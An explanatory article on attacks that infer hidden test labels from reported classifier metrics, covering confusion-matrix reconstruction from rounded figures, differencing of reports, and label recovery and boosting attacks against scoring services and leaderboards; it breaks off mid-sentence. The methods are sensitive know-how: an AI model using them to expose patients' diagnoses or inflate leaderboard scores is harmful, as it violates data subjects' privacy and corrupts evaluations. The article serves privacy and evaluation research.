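# Attacks that use only a model's reported performance figures

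## Performance figures and what the attacker is assumed to know

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or patients into those with and without a disease. To evaluate a classifier, its developers run it on a test set, a collection of cases whose true classes (their labels) they already know, and report the results in a few figures such as accuracy. Each of these metrics condenses hundreds or thousands of cases into one number, which can easily seem harmless because it contains no names.

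Attacks that use only performance figures work because computing a figure such as accuracy requires comparing predictions with true labels. The result therefore depends on those labels, and anyone who sees it learns something about them. Often this is only a little, but Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that one score, returned for one carefully built set of predictions, can be enough to recover every hidden label in a test set. How much an attack reveals depends mostly on which figure the attacker sees and what else the attacker knows or is allowed to do.

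### The figures, on one example

Take a test set of 200 patients, of whom 60 have a disease (the positive class) and 140 do not (the negative class). A classifier flags 65 of them as ill. The confusion matrix counts the patients by true class and predicted class:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 51 true positives (TP) | 9 false negatives (FN) | 60 |
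| Truly negative | 14 false positives (FP) | 126 true negatives (TN) | 140 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right, (51 + 126) / 200 = 0.885. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that it flags, 51/60 = 0.85. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag, 126/140 = 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, 51/65 = 0.785. Prevalence is the share of cases in the test set that are truly positive, 60/200 = 0.30.

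These figures hang together. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as an average of recall and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

In the example, accuracy is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.885. If the classifier is tested on 100 ill and 100 healthy patients instead, with the same recall and specificity, accuracy drops to 0.875 and precision rises to 0.895. Baygin and colleagues stress that accuracy depends on the test set as well as the model, though readers take it for a property of the model alone. This dependence makes it harder to compare models across datasets. It also helps an attacker, who can use the figures to infer something about the make-up of the test set. A few rounded percentages can be enough to determine all four counts in the table.

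The remaining metrics need more than a yes or no from the classifier. Most classifiers first produce a probability that the case is positive and then flag every case above some threshold. Log-loss grades the probabilities directly. Write yᵢ for the true label of case i (1 for positive, 0 for negative), pᵢ for the predicted probability that it is positive, and N for the number of cases. Then

log-loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

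Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each case, so log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Lower is better. Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier in the example gives a probability of 0.8 to every patient it flags and 0.1 to every patient it does not. Each true positive then contributes −ln 0.8 = 0.223, each true negative −ln 0.9 = 0.105, each false positive −ln 0.2 = 1.609 and each false negative −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The total over 200 patients is 67.9, so the log-loss is 0.340. A confident mistake adds a lot to the loss, and a probability of zero for the true label makes it infinite. The important feature for an attacker is that every case adds its own term, whose size depends on the label and on a probability that the person submitting the predictions can choose.

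The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at each threshold. The example has only two distinct probabilities, so its curve has three points: nobody flagged (0, 0), the classifier as described (0.10, 0.85), and everybody flagged (1, 1). The AUC is the area under this curve, which equals the share of positive-negative pairs that the classifier ranks in the right order, with ties counting half. Of the 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs here, the classifier ranks 6,426 correctly, ties 1,848 and reverses 126, so the AUC is (6,426 + 924) / 8,400 = 0.875. Only the order of the scores affects the AUC, as Whitehill (2015) points out in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*. Halving every probability would change the log-loss but not the AUC.

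### White-box, black-box and gray-box access

Security researchers usually classify attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows about the target. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sets out the common scheme in its taxonomy of these attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its developers fixed before training). This is a very strong assumption, which NIST justifies mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was built but may be able to query it, that is, send it inputs and receive predictions. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between.

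Authors define "gray-box" differently. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training), one who knows the parameters but not the training data, and one with other data from the same distribution. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, use the term more narrowly. Their attacker can query the model, knows the structure of the training data and holds a portion of it, but has no detailed knowledge of the model's internals. They add that some work described as black-box is gray-box by this definition. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, apply the term only to knowledge of the model's internals. Their attacker sees some layers of a neural network completely and other layers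 not at all.

Wu and Cao's definition of a gray-box attacker includes someone who holds a tenth of the training data and no parameters. Mazzone and colleagues' definition excludes that person but includes someone who holds two layers of the network and no training data, whom Wu and Cao exclude. NIST's range includes both attackers.

An attacker who sees only figures for a whole dataset does not fit neatly into any of these schemes. This attacker is weaker than a black-box attacker, who can at least submit a case of their own and see the model's prediction. But the attacker also has information that ordinary queries do not provide, because accuracy is calculated using the test set's true labels and a deployed model's predictions are not. A single scale from black-box to white-box cannot represent this difference, because it does not separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the labels.

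A scheme with several axes describes attackers better. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They sort attacks by whether the attacker can query the model interactively, how detailed the model's feedback is, and how good and how plentiful the attacker's other data are. The levels of feedback all concern single inputs: the predicted label only, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for every class. A figure computed over a whole test set would need its own level. The other axes apply well enough, and they suggest a workable meaning of "gray-box" for attacks that use performance figures: the attacker holds one or more reported metrics plus a stated list of side facts. The list is needed because the term alone does little to describe the threat.

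### Passive readers and users of scoring services

The distinction between passive and active attackers matters more than the one between white-box and black-box access. A passive attacker sees figures already published in a paper, a product sheet or a model's documentation. The attacker cannot request more figures and had no influence on the predictions behind the existing ones. Those predictions come from a model intended to predict accurately, so anything they reveal about the labels is incidental.

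The user of a scoring service is in a much stronger position. A scoring service takes submitted predictions, or a submitted model, and returns a metric computed on hidden data. Machine-learning contests are the best-known case. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a typical contest, in which the organiser publishes the test inputs and withholds their labels. A valid entry is a list of guessed labels. Participants may submit repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. Kaggle, the contest platform discussed in the paper, computes public scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another. It also limits how often participants may resubmit and, to some extent, how many digits the score has.

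*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting outside contests, in which a curator holds a sensitive dataset and scores outsiders' models on it. Sometimes the outsider sees the inputs and sends a list of predictions. In other cases the curator reveals neither inputs nor labels, so the outsider has to send a model for the curator to run.

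Unlike the reader, this user can choose predictions for what their score will reveal, even if those predictions are poor, and can base each submission on the scores of earlier ones. In the 200-patient example, someone who changes the guess for a single patient and resubmits will see accuracy rise or fall by 0.005, and the direction reveals that patient's label. Blum and Hardt note that participants with no intent to attack also pick up information about the hidden labels as they tune their models to the leaderboard. Small margins between competitors create an incentive to attack deliberately. Whitehill reports that first and second place in the 2015 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, differed by 0.0003 in AUC.

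### What else the attacker needs

Published attacks assume some combination of five side facts.

| Side fact | What the attacker gains from it | How the attacker may come by it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set size | Turns shares into counts: 0.885 of 200 is 177 correct cases | Papers and contest rules commonly state it |
| Class counts | Fixes how many positives and negatives there are to find | Dataset descriptions, or a calculation from several metrics |
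| Test inputs | Allows the attacker to form independent guesses about each case | Many contests publish them |
| The right to submit predictions | Allows the attacker to choose what is scored | An account with a scoring service |
| Individual predictions | Ties a figure about the whole set to particular cases | Query access to the model, or a released file of outputs |

The last row shows how average figures can reveal information about one person. Suppose a passive reader has the confusion matrix above and also knows which patients the classifier flagged. Before seeing any predictions, the reader would estimate each patient's chance of having the disease at 30%. The estimate is now 51/65, or about 78%, for a flagged patient and 9/135, or about 7%, for an unflagged one. The reader is still far from certain, because roughly 2 × 10²⁷ different assignments of labels to patients fit the same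 table and flags. But the reader has used a published summary and a list of flags to raise the estimate for an identifiable person from 30% to 78%.

Some attacks need little beyond the metric. In the log-loss attack of Aggarwal and colleagues, the attacker must know the number of test cases and be able to submit predictions, but needs no test inputs or trained model. The attack works for any classification task. If the service adds noise to its scores, the attacker must also know an upper limit on the error. The single-score version assumes arithmetic of unlimited precision; with ordinary computer arithmetic, the attacker may have to submit several times. Someone who only reads a published log-loss cannot use this attack, because it depends on choosing the predictions.

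Other attacks combine the metric with other information, and they depend heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. Whitehill gives one attack on the AUC that requires guesses that are already very accurate and the exact number of positives and negatives, which he calls rather strong prior knowledge. Another of his attacks doesn't need the class counts but starts from the contestant's own probability for each test case, which requires the test inputs and a trained model. Matthews and Harel, whose 2013 work Whitehill summarises, recovered missing labels from an ROC curve with high accuracy in a simulation with 100 cases where the attacker already knew 90 of the labels. Their result shows a risk to the remaining labels when most have leaked, but gives little reason to worry about a dataset whose labels are all still hidden.

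### What can leak

An attacker may try to learn four kinds of information. The first is test labels, which every metric discussed so far depends on. These are the answers in a contest, and may be diagnoses in a medical dataset. The second is protected attributes, such as sex or race. These matter when an organisation reports how a metric differs between groups, such as a gap in recall between men and women, because computing the difference requires each person's group. The third is facts about training records, including whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which researchers call membership. The fourth is properties of the model itself, such as which kinds of error it makes, which can help an attacker plan another attack.

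NIST divides privacy attacks into attacks on training data and attacks on models. Its list covers inferring membership, inferring sensitive attributes of training records and extracting models, but not recovering the labels of a test set. Yet test labels are what performance figures expose most directly. The figures expose training records much less directly. One early membership attack that Wu and Cao describe uses whether the model classifies an individual record correctly and the loss on that record. An average over a dataset cannot replace either of these, though a published average may help the attacker interpret them.

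The best-known formal protection against all such inferences is differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that turns a dataset into a published figure. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets that differ in a single record and any set of possible outputs, the probability of an output in that set under one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability under the other. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so nobody can learn much about any one record from the output. With ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is about 148, which is very weak protection. Publishing an exact accuracy is not differentially private for any ε. In the example, changing one patient's label moves the figure from 0.885 to either 0.880 or 0.890. The output 0.885 then has probability one under the original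 dataset and zero under the changed one, and no finite multiple of zero is one. The procedure therefore has to include some randomness, usually as noise added to the figure. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as a rigorous defence against their own attacks on loss scores, provided the curator adds more noise than those attacks can tolerate.

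## Recovering the confusion matrix from a few rounded figures

Many papers print accuracy, recall and specificity but leave out the confusion matrix. A passive reader can often rebuild it, and so learn how many people in the test set had the disease. The calculation starts from the identity in which accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, weighted by prevalence. Subtracting specificity from both sides leaves

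accuracy − specificity = prevalence × (recall − specificity)

and dividing by the bracket gives

prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity)

For the 200 patients, the share of positives is (0.885 − 0.90) / (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.015 / −0.05 = 0.30, so the test set contains 60 positives and 140 negatives. A recall of 0.85 means 51 true positives and 9 false negatives, and a specificity of 0.90 means 126 true negatives and 14 false positives. A reader who doesn't know the size of the test set can still calculate the same table as percentages: 25.5% true positives, 4.5% false negatives, 63% true negatives and 7% false positives.

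Other combinations of metrics work too. Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, give the same formula in terms of error rates, and another for papers that report precision instead of specificity:

prevalence = precision × (1 − accuracy) / (precision + recall − 2 × precision × recall)

With a precision of 51/65, this again gives 0.30.

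The precision formula works on published results. Bowes and colleagues applied it to an influential study by Elish and Elish of models that predict which parts of a program contain faults. For one dataset, it gave a prevalence of 0.9037, although only 9.7% of the modules were faulty. Bowes and colleagues inferred that the study had treated fault-free modules as the positive class. If so, the formula gives the shares of faulty modules in the study's four datasets as 0.0963, 0.0689, 0.1538 and 0.0630, close to the documented 0.097, 0.069, 0.154 and 0.063. Elish and Elish never replied to requests for confirmation, but the close match on all four datasets leaves little doubt that the inference is correct.

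Four counts do not identify anyone by themselves, but they give an attacker the side facts that some other attacks require.

### When the formula fails

If recall equals specificity, accuracy equals both of them whatever the class mix, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Rounding causes almost as much trouble when recall and specificity are nearly equal. Baygin and colleagues show this with two constructed reports. An accuracy of 0.83, a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 place prevalence between 0.133 and 0.267. An accuracy of 0.90, a recall of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90 are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 1. The precision formula avoids this problem because its denominator is zero only when precision and recall are both 1 or both 0.

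The three figures must also come from the same threshold. Baygin and colleagues test one model at several thresholds on 2,000 cases, of which 10% are positive. At a threshold of 0.50, recall is 0.820 and specificity is 0.940, so accuracy is 0.928. At a threshold of 0.28, recall is 0.950 and specificity is 0.807. A reader who combines the accuracy at 0.50 with the recall and specificity at 0.28 gets a prevalence of 0.85 instead of 0.10, with no sign of the error. Some other mixtures give a prevalence below 0 or above 1, which the reader can recognize as an error.

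Averaging scores over folds causes a subtler error. In cross-validation, developers split the data into several parts (folds), test a model on each fold after training it on the others, and often report the mean of the scores. The formula is still exact if every fold has the same size and class mix, but only approximate if the folds differ. In an example with five folds, Baygin and colleagues obtain a prevalence of 0.2126 from the averaged scores, when the true value is 0.2000. That estimate is close enough to indicate the class mix, but not to determine the counts.

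Finally, some authors define the metrics in their own way. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a highly cited paper on skin lesions that computed recall for each class in turn and averaged the results, weighted by class size. Recall calculated this way always equals accuracy, so the formula returns a prevalence of 1 for any dataset.

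### Rounding and the tables that remain

Published figures are rounded, so a recall printed as 0.850 could be anything from 0.8495 to 0.8505. Putting the range for each published figure into the formula for the 200 patients gives a prevalence between 0.28 and 0.32, or 56 to 64 positives.

The reader can do better by requiring patient counts to be whole numbers. Suppose the reader knows that the test set has 200 patients, but not how many are in each class. If each class has at least one patient, about 1.4 million confusion matrices are possible. A short program can compute the three metrics for each matrix, round them, and keep the matrices that match the published figures.

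When the figures are given to three decimals (accuracy 0.885, recall 0.850 and specificity 0.900), only the correct matrix remains. With fewer than 200 negatives, a specificity of 0.900 requires the number of negatives to be a multiple of 10. A recall of 0.850 then requires the number of positives to be a multiple of 20. Of the nine candidates from 20 to 180, only 60 positives give the 177 correctly classified cases that the accuracy implies.

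At two decimals the report reads 0.89, 0.85 and 0.90. Putting these numbers straight into the formula gives a prevalence of 0.20, or 40 positives instead of 60. The ranges allow anything from 0 to 0.40. Enumeration leaves 29 matrices, with between 26 and 75 positives. (This assumes that halves round up, so that 0.895 would appear as 0.90. A program that keeps both ends of each range finds 35.)

Extra information quickly shortens the list of possible matrices. If the paper also gives precision as 0.78, only two matrices remain, one with 59 positives and one with 60. If the reader knows the class counts from a description of the dataset, figures rounded to two decimals are enough to recover the matrix.

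| What the reader has | Matrices left at three decimals | Matrices left at two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recall, specificity and the total of 200 | 1 | 29 |
| The same, plus precision | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy, recall, specificity and the class counts, 60 and 140 | 1 | 1 |

With 60 positives, one more true positive raises recall by 0.017. Neighbouring two-decimal figures are only 0.01 apart, so a printed recall can match only one count. The same is true of any class of fewer than 100 cases at two decimals, or fewer than 1,000 at three. In a larger class, several counts share the same printed figure. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 100 positives and 900 negatives in which nine matrices fit at two decimals and only one fits at four. Rounding to a given precision therefore protects small test sets least, and these are common in medicine.

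### Tools that already do this

Researchers have automated these calculations to compare and check published results. To compare fault-prediction models whose developers had reported different metrics, Bowes and colleagues wrote a program that applies their formulas repeatedly until it can derive no more metrics. They used it to rebuild confusion matrices for 601 models from 42 studies. *DConfusion* (Bowes, Hall and Gray, 2014) developed the technique further. The technique was also good at finding mistakes. When the formulas would not work on one paper's figures, its authors confirmed a typographical error.

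Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, then used DConfusion on a larger scale. They took 2,456 results from 49 papers on fault prediction and tried to reconstruct the confusion matrix behind each. For 823 results the papers reported too little, which leaves 1,633, or about two-thirds, that could be rebuilt. Their breakdown of the checks has slightly different numbers:

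| Outcome of the check | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1,479 | 60.2% |
| Inconsistent | 262 | 10.7% |
| Too little information to check | 715 | 29.1% |

Shepperd and colleagues do not explain the gap between 823 and 715. It may exist because some of their checks, such as whether a metric lies within its possible range, do not need a complete matrix. They found inconsistent matrices in 16 of the 49 papers.

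The two-thirds figure matters most to an attacker, because it means most of these authors had published enough, intentionally or not, for an outsider to recover the full table. The share may not carry over to other fields. The sample came from an existing review of a single topic, and one paper can dominate the share, since papers contributed from 1 to 751 results, with a median of 12. The cases were pieces of software, so the recovered counts contained no information about people.

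Fazekas and Kovács criticise DConfusion for ignoring averaging over folds and accumulated rounding errors, so that it can flag correct results as inconsistent. Their own tests allow for both. The basic test supports 20 metrics. Given the class counts, it searches for any pair of true-positive and true-negative counts that reproduces every reported figure within its rounding range. Trying every pair is slow for large datasets, so the test tries only the possible counts for the smaller class and calculates which counts for the other class would fit. This makes it practical for millions of cases. In one example with 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, three metrics reported to four decimals leave only two possible matrices, which differ by a single true negative.

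Averages over folds need a different method, because every fold has its own unknown counts. Even five folds with about ten positives and ten negatives each allow some 10¹⁰ combinations of counts. Fazekas and Kovács avoid listing them all by using integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. They do this for accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity).

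*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes a free Python package that runs both tests. The user enters the reported figures, their precision and the design of the experiment, and the package checks whether they are compatible. In the demonstration, the figures pass for a model with 81 true positives out of 100 and 850 true negatives out of 1,000. If the user enters 110 positives instead of 100, the package reports an inconsistency. This helps catch errors, but it also lets a reader who doesn't know the number of positives try different values and discard those that fail.

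Baygin and colleagues use the prevalence formula, enumeration and mlscorecheck together in their 2026 guide. One of their examples has 50 positives, 150 negatives, a recall of 0.8400 and a specificity of 0.9400. Accuracy must be 0.9150, so enumeration shows that a printed value of 0.9133 is wrong, though a human reader would probably accept it. They also warn against calling a report wrong when it only lacks the information needed for a check.

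*An audit of machine learning experiments on software defect prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) discusses DConfusion and the later tests purely as ways to find errors in the literature. Nobody built these tools to extract confidential information, but a program that looks for a matrix compatible with the reported figures needs little change to disclose that matrix. The basic test of Fazekas and Kovács stops at the first compatible matrix it finds, and without that stopping rule it would list them all.

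Consistency tests have exposed details that papers had not stated. Fazekas and Kovács examined a paper that predicted preterm birth from a dataset of 38 positive and 262 negative records. It reported an average accuracy of 0.9447, recall of 0.9139 and specificity of 0.9733. None of the 918 possible ways to divide the records into five folds could produce these figures. The paper mentioned artificially increasing the positives to 244 but left unclear whether the added records were used for testing as well as training. With 244 positives in the test data, the figures are possible. The simple formula supports this explanation, since it gives a prevalence of 0.48, which matches 244 out of 506 and is far from 38 out of 300. Another team had already reached the same explanation by reimplementing 11 papers on this problem, including this one.

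The same authors had earlier studied 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. These images have a black border outside a circular field of view, and most papers do not say whether they counted the border pixels as test cases. About 30% of the scores were inconsistent with both including and excluding the border. Each of the others was consistent with exactly one of these options, so it was possible to tell whether the border pixels had been counted.

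### Comparing two reports

The attacks so far use one report to learn facts about a group. Comparing two reports on nearly the same group, a technique known as differencing, can reveal facts about one person. Suppose a hospital reports that its model classifies 177 of 200 patients correctly, then adds one patient to the test set and reports 178 of 201. The model must have classified the new patient correctly, since otherwise the count would still be 177. A reader who knows which patient was added therefore learns that the model classified that person correctly.

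Accuracy alone does not reveal the diagnosis, because a correct classification could mean either an ill patient whom the model flagged or a healthy one whom it did not. A reader who also knows the model's prediction for this patient can infer the diagnosis. Confusion matrices from before and after the patient was added reveal it without the prediction, because exactly one of the four counts rises by one. If false negatives go from 9 to 10, for example, the new patient has the disease and the model missed it.

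The hospital need not publish the matrices themselves. The original figures were 0.885, 0.850 and 0.900, and each of the four possibilities leads to a different set of new ones:

| The added patient | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 0.886 | 0.852 | 0.900 |
| Ill, not flagged | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 0.886 | 0.850 | 0.901 |
| Healthy, flagged | 0.881 | 0.850 | 0.894 |

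Rounding to two decimals turns both rows for correctly classified patients into 0.89, 0.85 and 0.90, so the reader can no longer tell whether such a patient is ill. The rows for misclassified patients remain distinct and still reveal whether those patients are ill.

Differencing works only if the predictions for the original 200 patients stay the same. If the developers retrained the model or moved the threshold between the reports, 178 of 201 could also mean that the model misclassified the new patient but corrected one earlier mistake. The reader also needs to know that the test sets differ only by this one patient, and who that patient is. If another patient was removed at the same time, the change in the counts reflects both patients.

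Adding several patients at once gives partial protection. If the model was right about 177 of 200 patients and two more are added, a new score of 178 of 202 means that it got one right and one wrong, but not which. A score of 179 means that it got both right, and 177 that it got both wrong, so a reader can sometimes learn the result for every new patient.

The reports can also be published at the same time. A hospital that publishes one confusion matrix for all 201 patients and another for the 200 treated at its main site also reveals the result for the one patient treated elsewhere.

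## Recovering test labels from accuracy scores

A passive reader has to wait for two reports that differ by one patient, but the user of a scoring service can produce a similar pair at any time by submitting two lists of predictions that differ in one place and seeing whether the score rises or falls.

### One prediction at a time

Suppose a test set has four cases with hidden labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. The attacker predicts 1 for every case, then changes one prediction at a time, always starting again from the original list:

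| Predictions submitted | Accuracy | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | Two of the four labels are 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | The score fell, so the first label is 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | The score rose, so the second label is 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | The score rose, so the third label is 0 |

The attacker can infer that the fourth label is 1 without another submission, because two labels are 1 and the attacker has found only one of them. The same method recovers n labels with n submissions. *On Two Problems of Information Theory* (Erdős and Rényi, 1963) described it as a way to guess a hidden sequence of zeros and ones.

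The attacker needs only the number of test cases and permission to submit predictions, not a model or the test inputs. The attack recovers a label for each position in the list, so linking a label to a person requires knowing who is in that position.

Each change moves accuracy by 1/n, and the attacker can see this directly only if the service reports enough digits. Blum and Hardt give Kaggle's rounding step in 2015 as 0.00001, which is fine enough for test sets of up to 100,000 cases. An attacker can also work around coarser rounding. With 1,000 cases and scores rounded to two decimals, a change of 0.001 usually doesn't alter the reported score, but the attacker can keep changing predictions one at a time until the score moves from 0.50 to 0.51. Exactly 505 predictions are then correct, and any single change that lowers accuracy returns the reported score to 0.50.

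If the service scores only part of the test set, some changes do not affect the score, so the attacker can tell which cases are scored. A limit on submissions is a more serious obstacle, because at five a day it would take 200 days to recover 1,000 labels.

Hiding the scores and showing only a ranking does not stop the attack either. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a version for leaderboards that rank each account by its best score. The attacker submits a random list of predictions from one account and the same list with one prediction changed from another. The ranks show which list is better. The account that is behind then submits the leader's list with one further prediction changed. If it overtakes the leader, the change was right and the attacker keeps it; otherwise, the original prediction was right. The attacker repeats this step until every prediction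 is correct, which takes about n + 1 submissions. This works only if the ranking separates lists that differ by a single correct prediction.

### The fewest submissions that could work

Changing one prediction at a time wastes most of the information in a score, because the attacker looks only at whether it went up or down. Erdős and Rényi found four lists that identify any five labels:

- 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
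- 1, 1, 1, 0, 0
- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0
- 0, 1, 1, 0, 1

Suppose the hidden labels are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The four lists then get 2, 2, 3 and 4 predictions right. The first two lists make opposite predictions for the last two cases, so they get a total of two of those predictions right whatever the labels are. Their other two correct predictions must come from the first three cases, where both lists predict 1 for every case. Exactly one of the first three labels is therefore 1, and so is exactly one of the last two.

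The bottom two lists make opposite predictions for the last three cases, so three of their seven correct predictions come from those cases. The other four must come from the first two cases, so both lists are right about them, and the labels of those cases are 0 and 1. The third label must then be 0, and the last two are either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. They are 0 and 1, because the third list would have scored 5 if they were 1 and 0.

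A counting argument limits how far such savings can go. Accuracy on n cases takes at most n + 1 different values, so s submissions can produce at most (n + 1)ˢ different sequences of scores. There are 2ⁿ possible ways to label the cases, and the attacker can tell them all apart only if each leads to its own sequence. Hence (n + 1)ˢ must be at least 2ⁿ, which gives

s ≥ n / log₂(n + 1)

For 1,000 cases, the bound is 1,000 / 9.967 = 100.3, so recovering arbitrary labels exactly takes at least 101 submissions. This holds even if the attacker chooses each list after seeing the earlier scores. If the service rounds accuracy to two decimals, only 101 values are possible, and the minimum rises to only 151 submissions.

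The scores are less informative than the bound assumes because they are not spread evenly over the n + 1 possible values. If 1,000 labels are random, a list chosen in advance will almost always score between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores in such a narrow range carry about half as much information as evenly spread scores would. Erdős and Rényi used this to prove that an attacker who fixes all the lists in advance needs about 2n / log₂ n of them when n is large.

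Whether that many are enough is an old question about counterfeit coins. In 1960 Shapiro and Fine asked how many weighings on an accurate scale it takes to find the light coins among n, when any group of coins can go on the scale together. If the coins are test cases and the counterfeits are positives, weighing a group shows how many positives it contains. An attacker can get the same number from accuracy by predicting 1 for the group and 0 for everyone else, since

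correct predictions = n − (all positives) − (size of group) + 2 × (positives in group)

A submission that predicts 1 throughout gives the total number of positives, and each later submission is then equivalent to one weighing. The board game Mastermind has the same structure. One player guesses a hidden row of colours, and the other replies with the number of places that are right. With two colours, and ignoring the extra feedback about misplaced colours, that reply is accuracy multiplied by n.

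Erdős and Rényi proved that about 3.17n / log₂ n random lists can identify every possible labelling. About 2n / log₂ n are enough to identify a randomly chosen labelling with probability close to one. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (Martinsson, 2022) credits Cantor and Mills, and Lindström, with constructions that use about 2n / log₂ n weighings and never fail. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2020) outlines a simple version of the Cantor and Mills method in which some coins count negatively. This version identifies the counterfeits among 1,280 coins in 256 weighings.

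For 1,000 labels, 2n / log₂ n is about 200, but this is a rough guide because the corrections to the formula are still sizeable for that many labels. Nobody knows whether choosing each list in response to earlier scores would help much. Martinsson calls the remaining factor-of-two gap between the counting bound and the best constructions an important open problem.

Even when the scores are enough to determine the labels, computing the labels can be hard. Finding the hidden row from an arbitrary set of Mastermind guesses and replies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The attacker avoids this problem by choosing submissions whose scores are easy to decode. For two classes, Bshouty published an efficient method in 2009 that recovers n labels with only a constant multiple of n / log₂ n submissions.

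### The boosting attack

A contestant may want a high score more than a complete set of labels. The boosting attack of Blum and Hardt needs no clever design and works with any number of submissions:

1. Submit k lists of predictions, each made by tossing a fair coin for every case.
2. Keep the lists that score one half or more, and discard the rest.
3. For each case, predict the label that most of the kept lists gave it.

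Suppose the service scores 4,000 cases and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists of labels. Each list gets about 2,000 cases right, give or take 32. The attacker keeps the 500 or so lists that score above half. These get about 25 cases more than half right on average, an accuracy of 0.5063. On any given case, the correct label leads by an average of 6.3 votes out of 500. Chance moves this lead up or down by about 22 votes, so a list made from the majority labels is right for about 61% of cases.

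The same calculation shows how the gain depends on k and n. A kept list's accuracy exceeds one half by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the correct label's average lead in the vote grows like k/√n. The random variation in the votes grows only like √k. The ratio of the lead to this variation is √(k/n), and the score rises by an amount of that order. While the gain is small, quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles it.

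Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a gain of this order with probability two-thirds, even if each returned score is wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. For 4,000 cases this limit is about 0.016. Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005, so it doesn't prevent the attack.

The attacker does not get better at predicting, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the inputs. Selection and voting fit the final list only to the labels that the service scored. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 random labels. The public leaderboard used 4,000 of them, and the attacker did not need to know which. As submissions accumulated, the public score rose well above one half, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to that.

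Zheng improves the attack by reversing every prediction in a low-scoring list instead of discarding the list. A list that is right 49% of the time is right 51% of the time when reversed, so every submission contributes a useful vote. In his simulation with 1,000 labels, the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. The vote calculation above, adjusted for the extra lists, predicts 0.79.

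*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) weights each vote by how well its list scored. In the paper's simulations with two classes, this beat Blum and Hardt's simple majority.

These attacks also work when the service hides the test inputs and runs a submitted model on them. The model only has to convert each input into a random-looking bit that is always the same for that input.

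### A higher score is not the same as recovered labels

Two attackers with similar scores can know very different things about the labels. The table gives approximate scores for 4,000 random labels, calculated as above. It includes a block method, explained below. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) presents this method for any number of classes.

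| Method | Score after 100 submissions | Score after 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction at a time, guessing the rest | 51% | 62% |
| Boosting attack, low-scoring lists discarded | 54% | 61% |
| Block method | 56% | 69% |

After 1,000 submissions, the one-at-a-time attacker knows 999 labels with certainty and almost nothing about the other 3,001. The boosting attacker has almost the same score but is not certain of any label. If the labels are diagnoses, the first attacker learns 999 people's diagnoses, while the second attacker's confidence about each person's diagnosis rises from 50% to about 61%.

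With few submissions, boosting is the better way to climb a leaderboard, because its gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k, while recovering labels one at a time gains only half a case per submission. With many submissions, full recovery is better than either, but it needs exact scores, whereas boosting works with rough ones. Full recovery takes about 2n / log₂ n submissions for n labels, or about 670 for 4,000 labels, so an attacker with 1,000 submissions and exact scores could plausibly recover every label.

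### More classes make the attacks weaker

With m equally likely classes, random guessing is right for 1/m of the cases. Feldman and colleagues ask how far above 1/m an attacker can get with k submissions and no prior knowledge of the labels. They prove that, except with a small probability δ, the gain is less than

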